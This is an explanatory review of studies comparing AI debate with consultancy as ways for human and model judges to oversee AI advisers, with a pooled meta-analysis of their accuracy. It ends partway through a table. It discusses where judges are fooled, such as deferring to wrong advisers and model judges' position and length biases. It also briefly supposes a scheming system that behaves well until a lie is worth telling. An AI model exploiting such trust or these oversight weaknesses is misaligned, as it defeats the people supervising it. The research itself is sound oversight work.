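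In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges were correct in 183 of the 218 sessions where the consultant was right (83.9%) and in 86 of the 230 where it was wrong (37.4%). If the consultant had been right 90% of the time, judges would have been correct in about 79% of sessions, compared with 70.1% after debate. Consultancy and debate would have produced equal accuracy if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other groups of judges.

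| Judges | Accuracy when the consultant was right | Accuracy when the consultant was wrong | Accuracy after debate | q at which consultancy catches up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, all | 83.9% | 37.4% | 70.1% | 0.70 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream | 86.1% | 28.6% | 71.1% | 0.74 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical | 81.8% | 46.8% | 69.0% | 0.63 |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | about 88% | 60% | 84% | 0.86 |

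Mainstream judges did badly in consultancy because they sided with a wrong consultant in 71% of sessions, compared with 53% for sceptics.

These break-even points are rough. If sessions are independent, the 95% interval for the COVID-19 study runs from about 0.58 to 0.83. If the choice of debate judges accounts for three of debate's ten points, the break-even point falls to about 0.64. The figure for Michael and colleagues relies on an inferred 88% and only about 48 sessions of each kind. Its interval runs from roughly 0.5 to above 1, and a value above 1 would mean that debate wins however good the adviser is.

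When GPT-4 was the consultant, judges did better when it was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). The formula therefore implies that a more honest adviser would have lowered their scores, and that consultancy would beat debate only when q was below about 0.69. It is hard to believe that judges would have stayed so suspicious of an adviser that was nearly always right.

A judge can also agree with the adviser every time and score exactly q, the adviser's own accuracy. To beat this judge, debate must be more accurate than the adviser, which is difficult when the adviser knows the subject well. On the little-known technologies that Carro and colleagues used, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time when asked directly. People who read a debate in the main condition were right 57.6% of the time, so they would have done far better by accepting either model's direct answer.

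But a judge who always agrees with the adviser becomes less accurate if the adviser does. If the adviser in the COVID-19 study became right only 30% of the time, perhaps because it had started to pursue aims of its own, a judge who always agreed would score 30%. Judges who behaved as they did in the experiment would score 51%. Debate would still give about 70%, as long as the honest side argued as well as before. So debate gives some protection if the adviser gets worse, but people give up some accuracy by using it while the adviser is good.

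### Do people notice how good their adviser is?

The break-even calculation assumes that judges would trust the adviser equally whatever q was. If they knew it was usually right, they would presumably agree with it more. Suppose this raised their accuracy to 95% when the adviser was right and lowered it to 15% when the adviser was wrong. With q at 0.9, they would score 87% instead of 79%.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people adjust their trust in this way. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always contradicted the participant. The table shows how many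 participants it won over in that conversation.

| Experiment | Did participants learn the right answers? | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time before | Adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (GPT-4.5, 123 people) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (GPT-4.5, 128 people) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (chat with a model) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (chat with a model) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
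| 4 (GPT-5) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 (human adviser) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

When people got feedback after each conversation, they relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, an adviser's record had no detectable effect on how much people relied on it, even after four wrong answers in a row. The third experiment is the best evidence for this because it randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, while the first two took place at different times.

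People could detect some bad arguments. In the early conversations of the third experiment, participants without feedback came around to the model's view 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But they didn't carry their doubts over to the next question. Participants in the COVID-19 study showed a similar but smaller difference. When the consultant contradicted their first answer, they switched 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% if it was wrong.

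Supervisors need debate most on questions where nobody can give them prompt feedback. On such questions, their trust in the adviser might not change when its accuracy does, so holding the two accuracies fixed may be more realistic than it looks. However, Jones and colleagues never told participants how often the adviser was right, whereas a supervisor might learn this from tests on other questions. Five short conversations may also be too few for people to notice a pattern.

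Earned trust can also be dangerous. In the third experiment, the last question was always one that the participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. When participants had received feedback and the model had been right four times, it talked 67% of them out of the right answer. People worry that a scheming system could exploit this kind of trust by behaving well until a lie was worth telling.

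The fourth experiment also suggests that Michael and colleagues' break-even point may not apply to AI advisers, because the consultants in that comparison were people. Across all conversations in the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded participants 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. If people trust models more than they trusted those human consultants, they may catch fewer of a model's mistakes.

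### Reading both sides before asking the adviser

Recchia and colleagues compared an ordinary AI adviser with the same adviser plus extra help. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban. They first guessed alone, then chatted with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model that they knew was usually right. Half of them read an argument for each answer before the chat. The model had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly.

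The table sets the results beside those of their second study, in which nobody argued for the opposing answer.

| Study | What participants had | Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (first guess) | 192 | 55% |
| 1 | Chat with the model | about 96 | 69% |
| 1 | Both arguments, then chat | about 96 | 73% |
| 1 | *The model alone* | – | 75% |
| 2 | Online research without AI | 10 | 73% |
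| 2 | GPT-4's answer, then research | about 53 | 74% |
| 2 | GPT-4's answer and suggested checks, then research | about 53 | 73% |
| 2 | *GPT-4 alone* | – | 75% |

In the first study, people who read both arguments did four points better than people who only chatted, but the difference wasn't significant. If judgments are independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 10 points, so a useful benefit can't be ruled out. The study also doesn't show that people improved on the model's own answers. Those who only chatted were significantly less accurate than the model alone (p = 0.003), and those who read both arguments were about as accurate as the model.

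The arguments did seem to help when the model's own answer was wrong. The researchers didn't plan this comparison in advance, but the p-value was below 0.001. With about 96 such judgments in each group, a p-value that small would require a gap of about 23 points in an ordinary test. But a 23-point gap on a quarter of the questions adds less than six points to overall accuracy. An open consultant is therefore harder for debate to beat, because debate helps only on the questions the consultant gets wrong.

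Participants chose the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's own answer was wrong. Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right in about 82% of the other cases. These figures are close to the 37% and 84% in the COVID-19 study, even though the adviser there was right only about half the time. The tasks differ, and half of these participants had read both arguments, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it gives some support to the idea that people's behaviour doesn't change much with q.

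The researchers read the 72 conversations to see how participants had caught the errors. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer this time. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that can keep a false story consistent. Telling participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning made no significant difference.

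The arguments made people's stated probabilities slightly less accurate. The group that didn't see the arguments had a Brier score about an eighth lower (p = 0.006), where lower is better. People who hadn't read the case against the model trusted it more, which improved their scores because the model was right on three out of four questions. The same trust would have hurt their scores if the adviser had been less reliable.

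These results looked worse than those of Bowman and colleagues, whose participants did better with a model than people or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that experiment's transcripts and found that on factual exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. They suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model, a strategy that stops helping once the model knows everything its supervisor knows. The conversations may also have been longer because the questions were harder. Message counts showed no such pattern on the reading questions from QuALITY.

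### Twenty minutes of research to check an answer

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. The questions covered much the same subjects as before, with surgery as the medical topic. For each question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and stated a new probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI tools, and gave a final probability.

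Half of them also got a checklist GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer. One question was which of two Lojban sentences correctly translated a remark about crying at a funeral. GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of the verb in each, since one meant "cry" and the other "scream".

The lists didn't improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (p = 0.19). In the first wave of 67 people, those with lists did significantly worse, at 72% compared with 74%. The difference disappeared in a second wave of 39 people, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The lists may have been too weak to test the idea properly. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

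After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they believed the model because they had found no evidence against it, which may explain the increase. But they might not have recognised such evidence in an unfamiliar field. One who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

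The ten people who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer reached about the same average accuracy, but their scores were much more spread out. Two of them got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen it, and two got 50% and 58%. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored exactly 75%, so the narrow spread in the other groups suggests that most people largely followed it. Seeing the answer may have lowered the scores of the best researchers and raised those of the worst. This is little more than a guess, because the group had only ten people and the experimenters hadn't assigned them at random.

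When the published version of their paper appeared in 2026, Recchia and colleagues knew of no oversight protocol that had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser. They note that they tested two simple protocols and not debate over several rounds. Carro and colleagues tested debate over several rounds later that year, but they assigned the consultant its answer, so their study doesn't show whether such debate beats open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues had already found no consistent advantage for open debate over open consultancy with language-model judges.

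### Asking people only when the AI is unsure

Other researchers have tried to help human raters by giving them a model that points out flaws in an answer. William Saunders and colleagues studied such critiques in 2022, and OpenAI followed with a model called CriticGPT in 2024. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but that people working with it couldn't outperform the AI alone.

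Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, avoided this problem by asking people only about the cases where the AI's confidence was low. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those judgments that agreed. The rater was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote among them. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when the researchers used the AI's verdict for sentences where its confidence was above 62% and the human majority's verdict for the rest.

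This worked because people got 71.3% of the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident right, while the AI got 60.5%. In the earlier formula, q is about 0.6 for these sentences, below the break-even points of 0.70 and 0.86. If debate can beat an adviser that chooses its own answer, it should have a good chance of doing so on these sentences.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of AI help, with an average of 72 raters in each group. In one, which resembled open consultancy, raters saw the AI's search results, evidence, reasoning and verdict. In another, a one-turn debate, they saw two such write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts. On the 280 uncertain sentences, neither did significantly better than no help. This counts as an eighth human experiment on debate under the rule used to select the seven papers, but its debate result is hard to pool because the paper reports it mainly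 through a chart and significance tests.

Raters who saw a single write-up did better when its verdict was right and worse when it was wrong. The debate had neither effect, and the researchers suspect that raters may have ignored it. Accuracy improved significantly, from 69.3% to 73.3%, only when raters saw search results with selected quotations and no reasoning or verdict. These raters also did significantly better than those who read the debate. Similarly, in the 2022 studies on QuALITY, excerpts from the story helped, and adding arguments to them did not help further. In both cases, judges could look at the sources themselves.

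When Jain and colleagues combined the AI's confident verdicts with majority votes from people who had this evidence, accuracy rose to 91.3%. In a later round, though, raters from the same pool had more practice, and their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer made a significant difference to their accuracy, and seeing the AI's full write-up with its verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

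## How large is the effect when the human studies are pooled?

Five experiments compared debate with assigned consultancy using human judges. On average across the experiments, judges were about nine percentage points more accurate after debate, with a cautious 95% interval of about 3 to 15 points. Nobody seems to have published a meta-analysis of these experiments, so the pooled figures are new calculations from the papers' reported results.

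The experiments differ in their tasks, judges and debaters, so any average calls for caution. But *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* argues that declining to pool the studies doesn't remove these differences. A reader who weighs the studies informally still has to account for them, and may do so more subjectively.

### Two ways to measure one study's result

The accuracy difference is the share of correct verdicts in debate minus the share in consultancy:

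d = p(debate) − p(consultancy)

Its standard error describes how far d would typically stray from the true value by chance. If n is the number of judgments under each protocol and the judgments are independent, then

SE(d) = √[ p(debate) × (1 − p(debate)) ÷ n(debate) + p(consultancy) × (1 − p(consultancy)) ÷ n(consultancy) ]

The 95% interval is the difference in accuracy, d, plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the human arm of the study by Michael and colleagues, judges were right in 130 of 154 debates and 71 of 96 consultancies. The difference is 10.5 points with a standard error of 5.3, so the interval extends about 10.5 points either way and just reaches zero.

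The difference is easy to read, but it can't be the same everywhere. Debate could add ten points to an accuracy of 60%, but not to one of 95%. The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of a correct verdict are the number of right verdicts divided by the number of wrong ones, and the odds ratio divides the odds in debate by the odds in consultancy. Statisticians pool its natural logarithm, which behaves better in averages:

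log odds ratio = ln[ (right ÷ wrong in debate) ÷ (right ÷ wrong in consultancy) ]

The standard error of the log odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. In the same example, the odds are 130 to 24 in debate and 71 to 25 in consultancy, or about 5.4 and 2.8. The odds ratio is 1.91, its logarithm is 0.65 and the standard error is 0.32. An odds ratio of 1 would mean the two protocols did equally well.

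### The five results side by side

A simple average would give a study with 172 judgments as much influence as one with 953. Inverse-variance weighting instead gives each study a weight w equal to 1 divided by its squared standard error, so precise results count for more:

pooled difference = sum of (w × d) ÷ sum of w

SE(pooled) = 1 ÷ √(sum of w)

The table uses the judges' final accuracy. Khan and colleagues report 953 judgments in total, and the calculation assumes an even split between debate and consultancy. All the intervals treat judgments as independent.

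| Comparison | Debate | Assigned consultancy | Difference (points) | 95% interval | Weight | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 84% of 154 | 74% of 96 | 10.5 | 0.0 to 20.9 | 10% | 1.91 (1.02 to 3.58) |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | 78% of 87 | 80% of 76 | −2.1 | −14.6 to 10.4 | 7% | 0.88 (0.41 to 1.88) |
| Khan and colleagues | 88% of about 476 | 78% of about 476 | 10.0 | 5.3 to 14.7 | 49% | 2.07 (1.46 to 2.94) |
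| Rahman and colleagues | 70.1% of 448 | 60.0% of 448 | 10.0 | 3.8 to 16.3 | 29% | 1.56 (1.18 to 2.06) |
| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% of 92 | 48.8% of 80 | 8.9 | −6.0 to 23.8 | 5% | 1.43 (0.78 to 2.61) |
| **Pooled** | | | **9.1** | **5.8 to 12.5** | 100% | **1.64 (1.32 to 2.04)** |

Khan and colleagues' experiment has about half the weight in the pooled average, and together with the COVID-19 study it has more than three quarters. The average therefore mostly reflects judges reading GPT-4-Turbo's arguments about science fiction and GPT-4o's arguments about COVID-19.

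Small choices about which figures to use barely change the pooled difference. In the COVID-19 study, for example, the consultant was wrong in 230 sessions and right in 218. Giving the two groups of sessions equal weight, as Khan and colleagues do in their definition of consultancy accuracy, would reduce that study's difference from 10.0 to 9.4 points and the pooled difference by 0.2 points. Counting all 324 people who answered the same question before and after reading a debate on little-known technologies, instead of the 92 in the main condition, would raise the pooled difference by 0.1 points.

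### Do the results differ by more than chance?

Cochran's Q measures how much the studies disagree, allowing for their precision:

Q = sum of w × (d − pooled difference)²

If all five studies had the same true effect, Q would average 4, its degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus one). Here Q is 3.4 (p = 0.49), and 92% of that comes from the GPT-4 arm.

I² converts Q into the share of the variation between results that chance doesn't explain:

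I² = (Q − degrees of freedom) ÷ Q, or zero if this is negative

Here it is zero. This looks like good evidence that debate helps by about the same amount everywhere, but five studies can't show that.

The random-effects model makes the problem easier to see. It assumes that each study has its own true effect and that these effects follow a normal distribution around an overall mean, with variance τ² (tau squared). The model adds τ² to each study's squared standard error before computing the weights, so large studies dominate less when true effects vary a lot. The common DerSimonian–Laird method estimates τ² from Q:

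τ² = (Q − degrees of freedom) ÷ (sum of w − sum of w² ÷ sum of w), or zero if this is negative

Since Q is below 4, the estimate of τ² is zero and the random-effects average is the same 9.1 points. But the tutorial *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis* warns that this method tends to underestimate τ² with fewer than about ten studies. *Novel approaches for random-effects meta-analysis of a small number of studies* also says that τ² is particularly hard to estimate from a small set of studies, and that an inaccurate estimate can make intervals too narrow.

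An I² of zero is compatible with identical true effects and with very different ones. If the true effects had a standard deviation of five points, debate would typically help by anywhere from zero to 20 points, depending on the setting. Even then, five studies of these sizes would give an I² of zero about a quarter of the time, and Q would be statistically significant only about 40% of the time. The 95% interval for the standard deviation of the true effects runs from zero to about 14 points. At the upper end, debate would do worse than consultancy in about three out of ten settings.

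The four results apart from the GPT-4 arm are oddly close together, between 8.9 and 10.5 points. Even if all four had the same true effect, sampling error would usually scatter them much more widely. Based on the rounded figures, they would agree this closely only about once in 700 attempts. That overstates how odd the agreement is, because these four were singled out after the fifth stood apart. Luck is the most likely explanation, so the agreement is not good evidence that the true effect is known to within a point or two.

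### An interval suited to five studies

The usual 95% interval, 5.8 to 12.5 points, treats the estimate of τ² as if it were exactly right. *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis* explains that this can lead to wrong conclusions when there are few studies, because the estimate is then often imprecise. *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward* (IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm, 2014) recommends that method because the DerSimonian–Laird approach often gives the wrong rate of false positives.

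The Hartung–Knapp method makes two changes, which *Evaluation of statistical methods used to meta‐analyse results from interrupted time series* sets out. It replaces 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution, which is 2.78 for five studies. It also multiplies the standard error by the square root of

q = sum of w × (d − pooled difference)² ÷ (number of studies − 1)

where the weights are those of the random-effects model. For the five comparisons, q is 0.85 and the interval is 4.8 to 13.5 points.

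The second change can make the interval too narrow when studies happen to agree closely. Without the GPT-4 arm, q falls to 0.01 and the method gives an interval of 9.4 to 10.6 points, which is far too narrow for four studies whose own intervals are between 9 and 30 points wide. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, examine a more conservative version meant to prevent such results, which never lets q fall below 1. Under that version, the interval for all five comparisons is 4.4 to 13.8 points. The small-sample intervals below use this version.

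### Judgments that share a judge or a question

These intervals are still too narrow if judgments by the same person, or about the same question, tend to turn out alike. If each cluster contains m judgments and ρ is the correlation between two judgments in the same cluster, the variance of an average grows by a factor known as the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

None of the papers reports ρ for its accuracy figures, so any correction is partly a guess. Doubling the variance is a reasonable start for the two largest studies. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges completed an average of 8.8 debates or 6.6 consultancies, so doubling corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.13 to 0.18. Khan and colleagues' judges each did about 23 sessions of each kind, so a ρ of only 0.05 would double the variance.

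Michael and colleagues' regression provides some evidence on how large ρ might be. It estimates how much judges differ in skill under each protocol, and its variances imply a ρ of about 0.06 in human debate, 0.13 in human consultancy, 0.20 in GPT-4 debate and 0.48 in GPT-4 consultancy. These values are on the log-odds scale and slightly overstate the correlation between actual verdicts. But they suggest that doubling is about right for human consultants, and that some people were much better than others at questioning GPT-4.

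Doubling could also be excessive. When the same judges answer the same questions under both protocols, a strong judge or an easy question raises accuracy under both, so its effect mostly cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. This applies best to Khan and colleagues' study, which rotated questions among protocols. The difference still varies with how much debate helps a particular judge or on a particular question.

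If the variances for Khan and colleagues and for Rahman and colleagues are doubled, the pooled difference is 8.6 points, with an ordinary interval of 4.3 to 12.8 and a small-sample interval of 2.6 to 14.6. The estimate falls slightly because the GPT-4 arm gets more weight. The small-sample interval would reach zero only if the variances of all five results were nearly four times as large as they are under independence.

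### Removing one study at a time

The next table repeats the calculation with different studies left out. Except where it states otherwise, it goes back to treating judgments as independent.

| Calculation | Pooled difference | Ordinary 95% interval | Small-sample 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five comparisons | 9.1 | 5.8 to 12.5 | 4.4 to 13.8 |
| Variances doubled for Khan and Rahman | 8.6 | 4.3 to 12.8 | 2.6 to 14.6 |
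| Variances doubled for all except Carro | 9.1 | 4.5 to 13.7 | 2.6 to 15.6 |
| Without Michael, human debaters | 8.8 | 5.0 to 12.7 | 2.4 to 15.2 |
| Without Michael, GPT-4 | 10.0 | 6.6 to 13.4 | 4.4 to 15.6 |
| Without either Michael comparison | 9.9 | 6.3 to 13.6 | 1.9 to 18.0 |
| Without Khan | 8.2 | 3.3 to 13.1 | 0.3 to 16.1 |
| Without Rahman | 8.5 | 4.1 to 13.0 | 1.3 to 15.8 |
| Without Carro | 9.0 | 5.2 to 12.8 | 2.7 to 15.3 |

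The estimate stays between 8 and 10 points whichever study is left out, but it is less precise without Khan and colleagues' experiment. The small-sample interval then almost reaches zero, and it would include zero if the calculation also allowed for clustering.

One row omits both of Michael and colleagues' comparisons because they aren't really independent. Both drew on the same group of judges, so anything unusual about that group would affect both results.

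None of these calculations can correct a bias within a study. If an experiment gave debate an unfair advantage, pooling carries that advantage into the average and makes it look more certain. For example, the debate judges in the COVID-19 study were hand-picked, which an earlier rough calculation suggested might account for three of that study's ten points. Using seven points instead would lower the pooled difference from 9.1 to 8.3. In Michael and colleagues' study, consultancy was introduced late, which could have shifted the result in either direction, and there is no good way to estimate by how much.

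### The same result in odds

The pooled odds ratio for the five comparisons is 1.64, so the odds of a correct verdict are about 64% higher in debate than in consultancy. The ordinary interval (1.32 to 2.04) and the small-sample interval (1.20 to 2.24) are both entirely above 1, so the conclusion that debate did better doesn't depend on the choice of measure.

The studies do look less alike on the log odds ratio scale, where Q rises to 4.8 and I² to 17%. Khan and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues both found a ten-point gain, but the first gain, from 78% to 88%, roughly doubles the odds, while the second, from 60% to 70%, raises them by a little over half. The COVID-19 study also now gets more weight than Khan and colleagues' study (40% and 29%), because log odds ratios are most precise when accuracy is near 50%, whereas differences are most precise when it is near 100%.

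Five studies can't settle whether the odds ratio or the percentage-point gain is the better measure, because that depends on which of them stays constant from one task to another. If the odds ratio is always 1.64, debate would raise accuracy from 60% under consultancy to 71%, from 78% to 85%, and from 90% to 94%. If the gain is always nine points, the results would be 69%, 87% and 99%. The odds ratio gives the more believable forecast for tasks on which consultancy already works well.

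### Counting from the judges' first answers

In two of the studies, judges answered both before and after the session, so we can compare how accuracy changed in each group. In the COVID-19 study, accuracy rose by 6.9 percentage points in debate and fell by 1.3 in consultancy, a gap of 8.3 points when calculated from unrounded figures (95% interval 1 to 16). In Carro and colleagues' study, it rose by 16.3 points in debate and fell by 2.5 in consultancy, a gap of 18.8 points (interval 2 to 36).

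Measured by final accuracy, debate's advantage was 10.0 and 8.9 points in the same two studies. These figures differ from those for improvement in accuracy only because the debate judges started 1.8 points ahead of the consultancy judges in the COVID-19 study and 9.9 points behind them in the other.

Subtracting the starting point in full overcorrects, because many judges changed their minds and most of any lead at the start disappeared by the end. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges who started out right were about 36 points more likely to finish right than those who started out wrong, averaged over the two protocols. A ten-point deficit at the start should therefore shrink to about 3.6 points by the end. Adding that back gives debate an advantage of 12.4 points, between the two extremes. The same adjustment for the COVID-19 study gives 9.5 points.

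The pooled difference is 9.2 points with these adjusted figures. It is 8.9 points (small-sample interval 3.1 to 14.8) with the raw changes for those two studies and final accuracy for the other three. The two estimates are close because the study with the large discrepancy has little weight.

Subtracting each person's first answer from their final one made the results less precise. The standard error rose from 3.2 to 3.7 points in the COVID-19 study and from 7.6 to 8.8 in the other, because the first answer only loosely predicted the final one, so subtracting it mostly added noise.

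Neither calculation is possible for the remaining comparisons. Khan and colleagues measured unaided accuracy on different questions. Michael and colleagues' judges stated probabilities at the start, but nearly all began close to 50%, so there was little initial accuracy to subtract.

### Could unpublished results change the average?

Researchers may be less likely to write up an experiment in which debate didn't help. Meta-analysts usually look for this bias by checking whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, since a small study often needs a large effect to be noticed. The standard advice is not to use this check with fewer than about ten studies. In this set, the two least precise results are also the two lowest, which is the opposite of what this bias would usually produce, but five results are too few to provide much evidence either way.

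About eight unpublished experiments the size of Michael and colleagues' human arm, each finding no difference, would lower the pooled difference from 9.1 to 5 points. A single experiment that found no difference across about 1,850 judgments, nearly twice as many as Khan and colleagues collected, would do the same. Eight hidden experiments seem unlikely, because each takes a lot of work and because people in this field have published disappointing results, including the GPT-4 arm and both of the 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues.

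Choices within published studies may be a bigger concern. None of the four papers in the average seems to have preregistered its comparison, so the researchers could have chosen exclusions, conditions or measures after seeing some of the data. If those choices slightly inflated the effect in each paper, the average would be too high even if no studies were missing.

### Experiments that don't belong in the average

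Parrish and colleagues' two studies compared debate with a baseline of excerpts for both answers, not with a consultant. Michael and colleagues also caution that their accuracies aren't comparable with those from the earlier studies, because they hid the text and sampled the questions somewhat differently.

If the single-turn study were included, its roughly 4,400 judgments in each condition would give it three times the weight of the other five results combined, assuming judgments are independent. Taking its effect as a loss of 2.5 points, the inverse-variance average would drop to 0.3 points, while the random-effects average would be 5.6 points, with an I² of 87%. The averages differ so much because the first mainly reflects the largest study, while the second weights the six results more equally. A supervisor couldn't use either one to decide whether to replace a consultant with a debate,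 or whether to add arguments to a set of excerpts.

Studies of open consultancy measure yet another effect. Recchia and colleagues compared open consultancy alone with open consultancy plus some further help, so participants in both groups had an adviser that was usually right. The four-point gain they found from reading both arguments first comes from adding to consultancy, while the nine points come from replacing an adviser that was wrong half the time. Jain and colleagues' one-turn debate doesn't belong in the average for much the same reason.

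Six of Khan and colleagues' seven trial experiments compare the right protocols, but they aren't independent of the main test. Including their 2,026 judgments would make the average look much more precise without adding new judges or a new kind of task.

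## Do language-model judges show the same pattern?

Researchers have used language models as judges far more often than they have used people, because models are cheap and quick. Carro and colleagues collected 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. Like people, model judges that can't see the source text do better after debate than after assigned consultancy, and the gap is wider for models. When model judges can see everything the debaters see, the results are mixed.

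### Models judging hidden stories

Khan and colleagues gave model judges the same 47 questions about science-fiction stories as their human judges. The models were right 76% of the time after debate, 54% after assigned consultancy and 48% with no help. Debate led consultancy by 22 percentage points with model judges, compared with 10 with human judges.

Most of the extra lead comes from the models' low accuracy with consultants, which at 54% was only four points higher than that of a judge who believed every consultant. On a larger set of 400 questions, more capable judges benefited more from debates than less capable ones did, but hardly any more from consultancy.

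Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to human judges' accuracy but lowered that of model judges. The models did best when they saw only verified quotes, worse with quotes and arguments, and worst with arguments alone. Similarly, in the 2022 experiments, excerpts from the story helped people and written arguments added nothing.

### Position, length and confidence

Khan and colleagues found that model judges tend to favour answers in a particular position, so swapping answers A and B in the same debate can change the verdict. The bias was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo, the weakest of the three judges, while GPT-4-Turbo was about as consistent as people. But the researchers also found that in 25% of cases, GPT-4-Turbo was more than 98% confident in a verdict that reversed when the answers were swapped.

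Model judges also favored long arguments. When the researchers asked debaters for 100, 200 or 300 words, the longer versions won more often, even when their quality was lower. People in the single-turn study had a similar weakness. Khan and colleagues responded by rejecting any argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words and by having models judge each debate in both orders. They also reworded their instructions because judges sometimes accepted quotes that the system had marked as unverified.

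GPT-4-Turbo differed most clearly from human judges in being overconfident on the same transcripts where they were underconfident. If a supervisor kept only the model's most confident verdicts, debate would still beat consultancy, but the consultancy verdicts that were kept would not be very accurate. Taking the majority of several verdicts from the model raised its accuracy by four points in debate but did not improve it in consultancy.

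### Nine tasks instead of one

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these results depended on hiding a story from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro argue before four judges: itself, the older Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Gemma 7B. In three tasks, the judge could not see a text that the debaters could. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw the same material as the debaters.

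Debate beat assigned consultancy on all nine tasks. It compared less favourably with judges who answered alone. The paper shows the accuracies only in charts, but it gives p-values for several of the differences.

| Type of task | Debate compared with assigned consultancy | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (3 tasks) | Better | Better for three judges; no gain for Gemma 7B |
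| Text only, nothing hidden (5 tasks) | Better | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro (p = 0.1); worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Images and text, nothing hidden (1 task) | Better, but the paper contradicts itself on whether the difference is significant | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Judges, even the weakest, did best when they could read the hidden text themselves. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate, and the evidence for that gain is weak because its p-value of 0.037 came from one of several comparisons. Kenton and colleagues think GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters knew nothing that it didn't.

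The results may be weak because developers train and test models mostly on direct questions, which may leave them unfamiliar with judging debates. The researchers' review of 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro misjudged gives this some support. In 11 of the 12 debates on formal logic, the judge made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's case. When people misjudged debates about stories, the most common cause was that the honest debater had used the evidence poorly. The tasks are very different, but better debaters alone would not have fixed the model's logical errors.

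Giving the judges worked examples or letting them reason in writing before the verdict did not significantly improve their accuracy, and written reasoning sometimes lowered it. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect either.

### When the model picks its own side

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with open debate, using the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro would have chosen itself. That answer was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden, and 71% of questions with images.

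Judges in open consultancy usually sided with the consultant, about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were much better at noticing a wrong answer and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

When the text was hidden, judges had higher overall accuracy in open consultancy than in debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and weaker judges did better in open consultancy. Kenton and colleagues still see an advantage for debate, because a developer who trains a model on the judge's verdicts particularly needs the judge to catch the model's mistakes.

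The earlier break-even estimates of how often an adviser must be right for consultancy to match debate assumed that judges would catch a wrong adviser equally often whether the adviser or the experimenter chose the answer. In this experiment, Kenton and colleagues' judges caught fewer errors when the consultant had chosen the answer, probably because a capable model's own mistakes fall on harder questions. If human judges also do this, the adviser would have to be right somewhat more often than estimated.

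### Judges who already know the answer

The human judges in Carro and colleagues' study knew little about the technologies in question, but most of the model judges knew a lot. The table shows how accurate six models were before and after reading the same kind of debate, when they were given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
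| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
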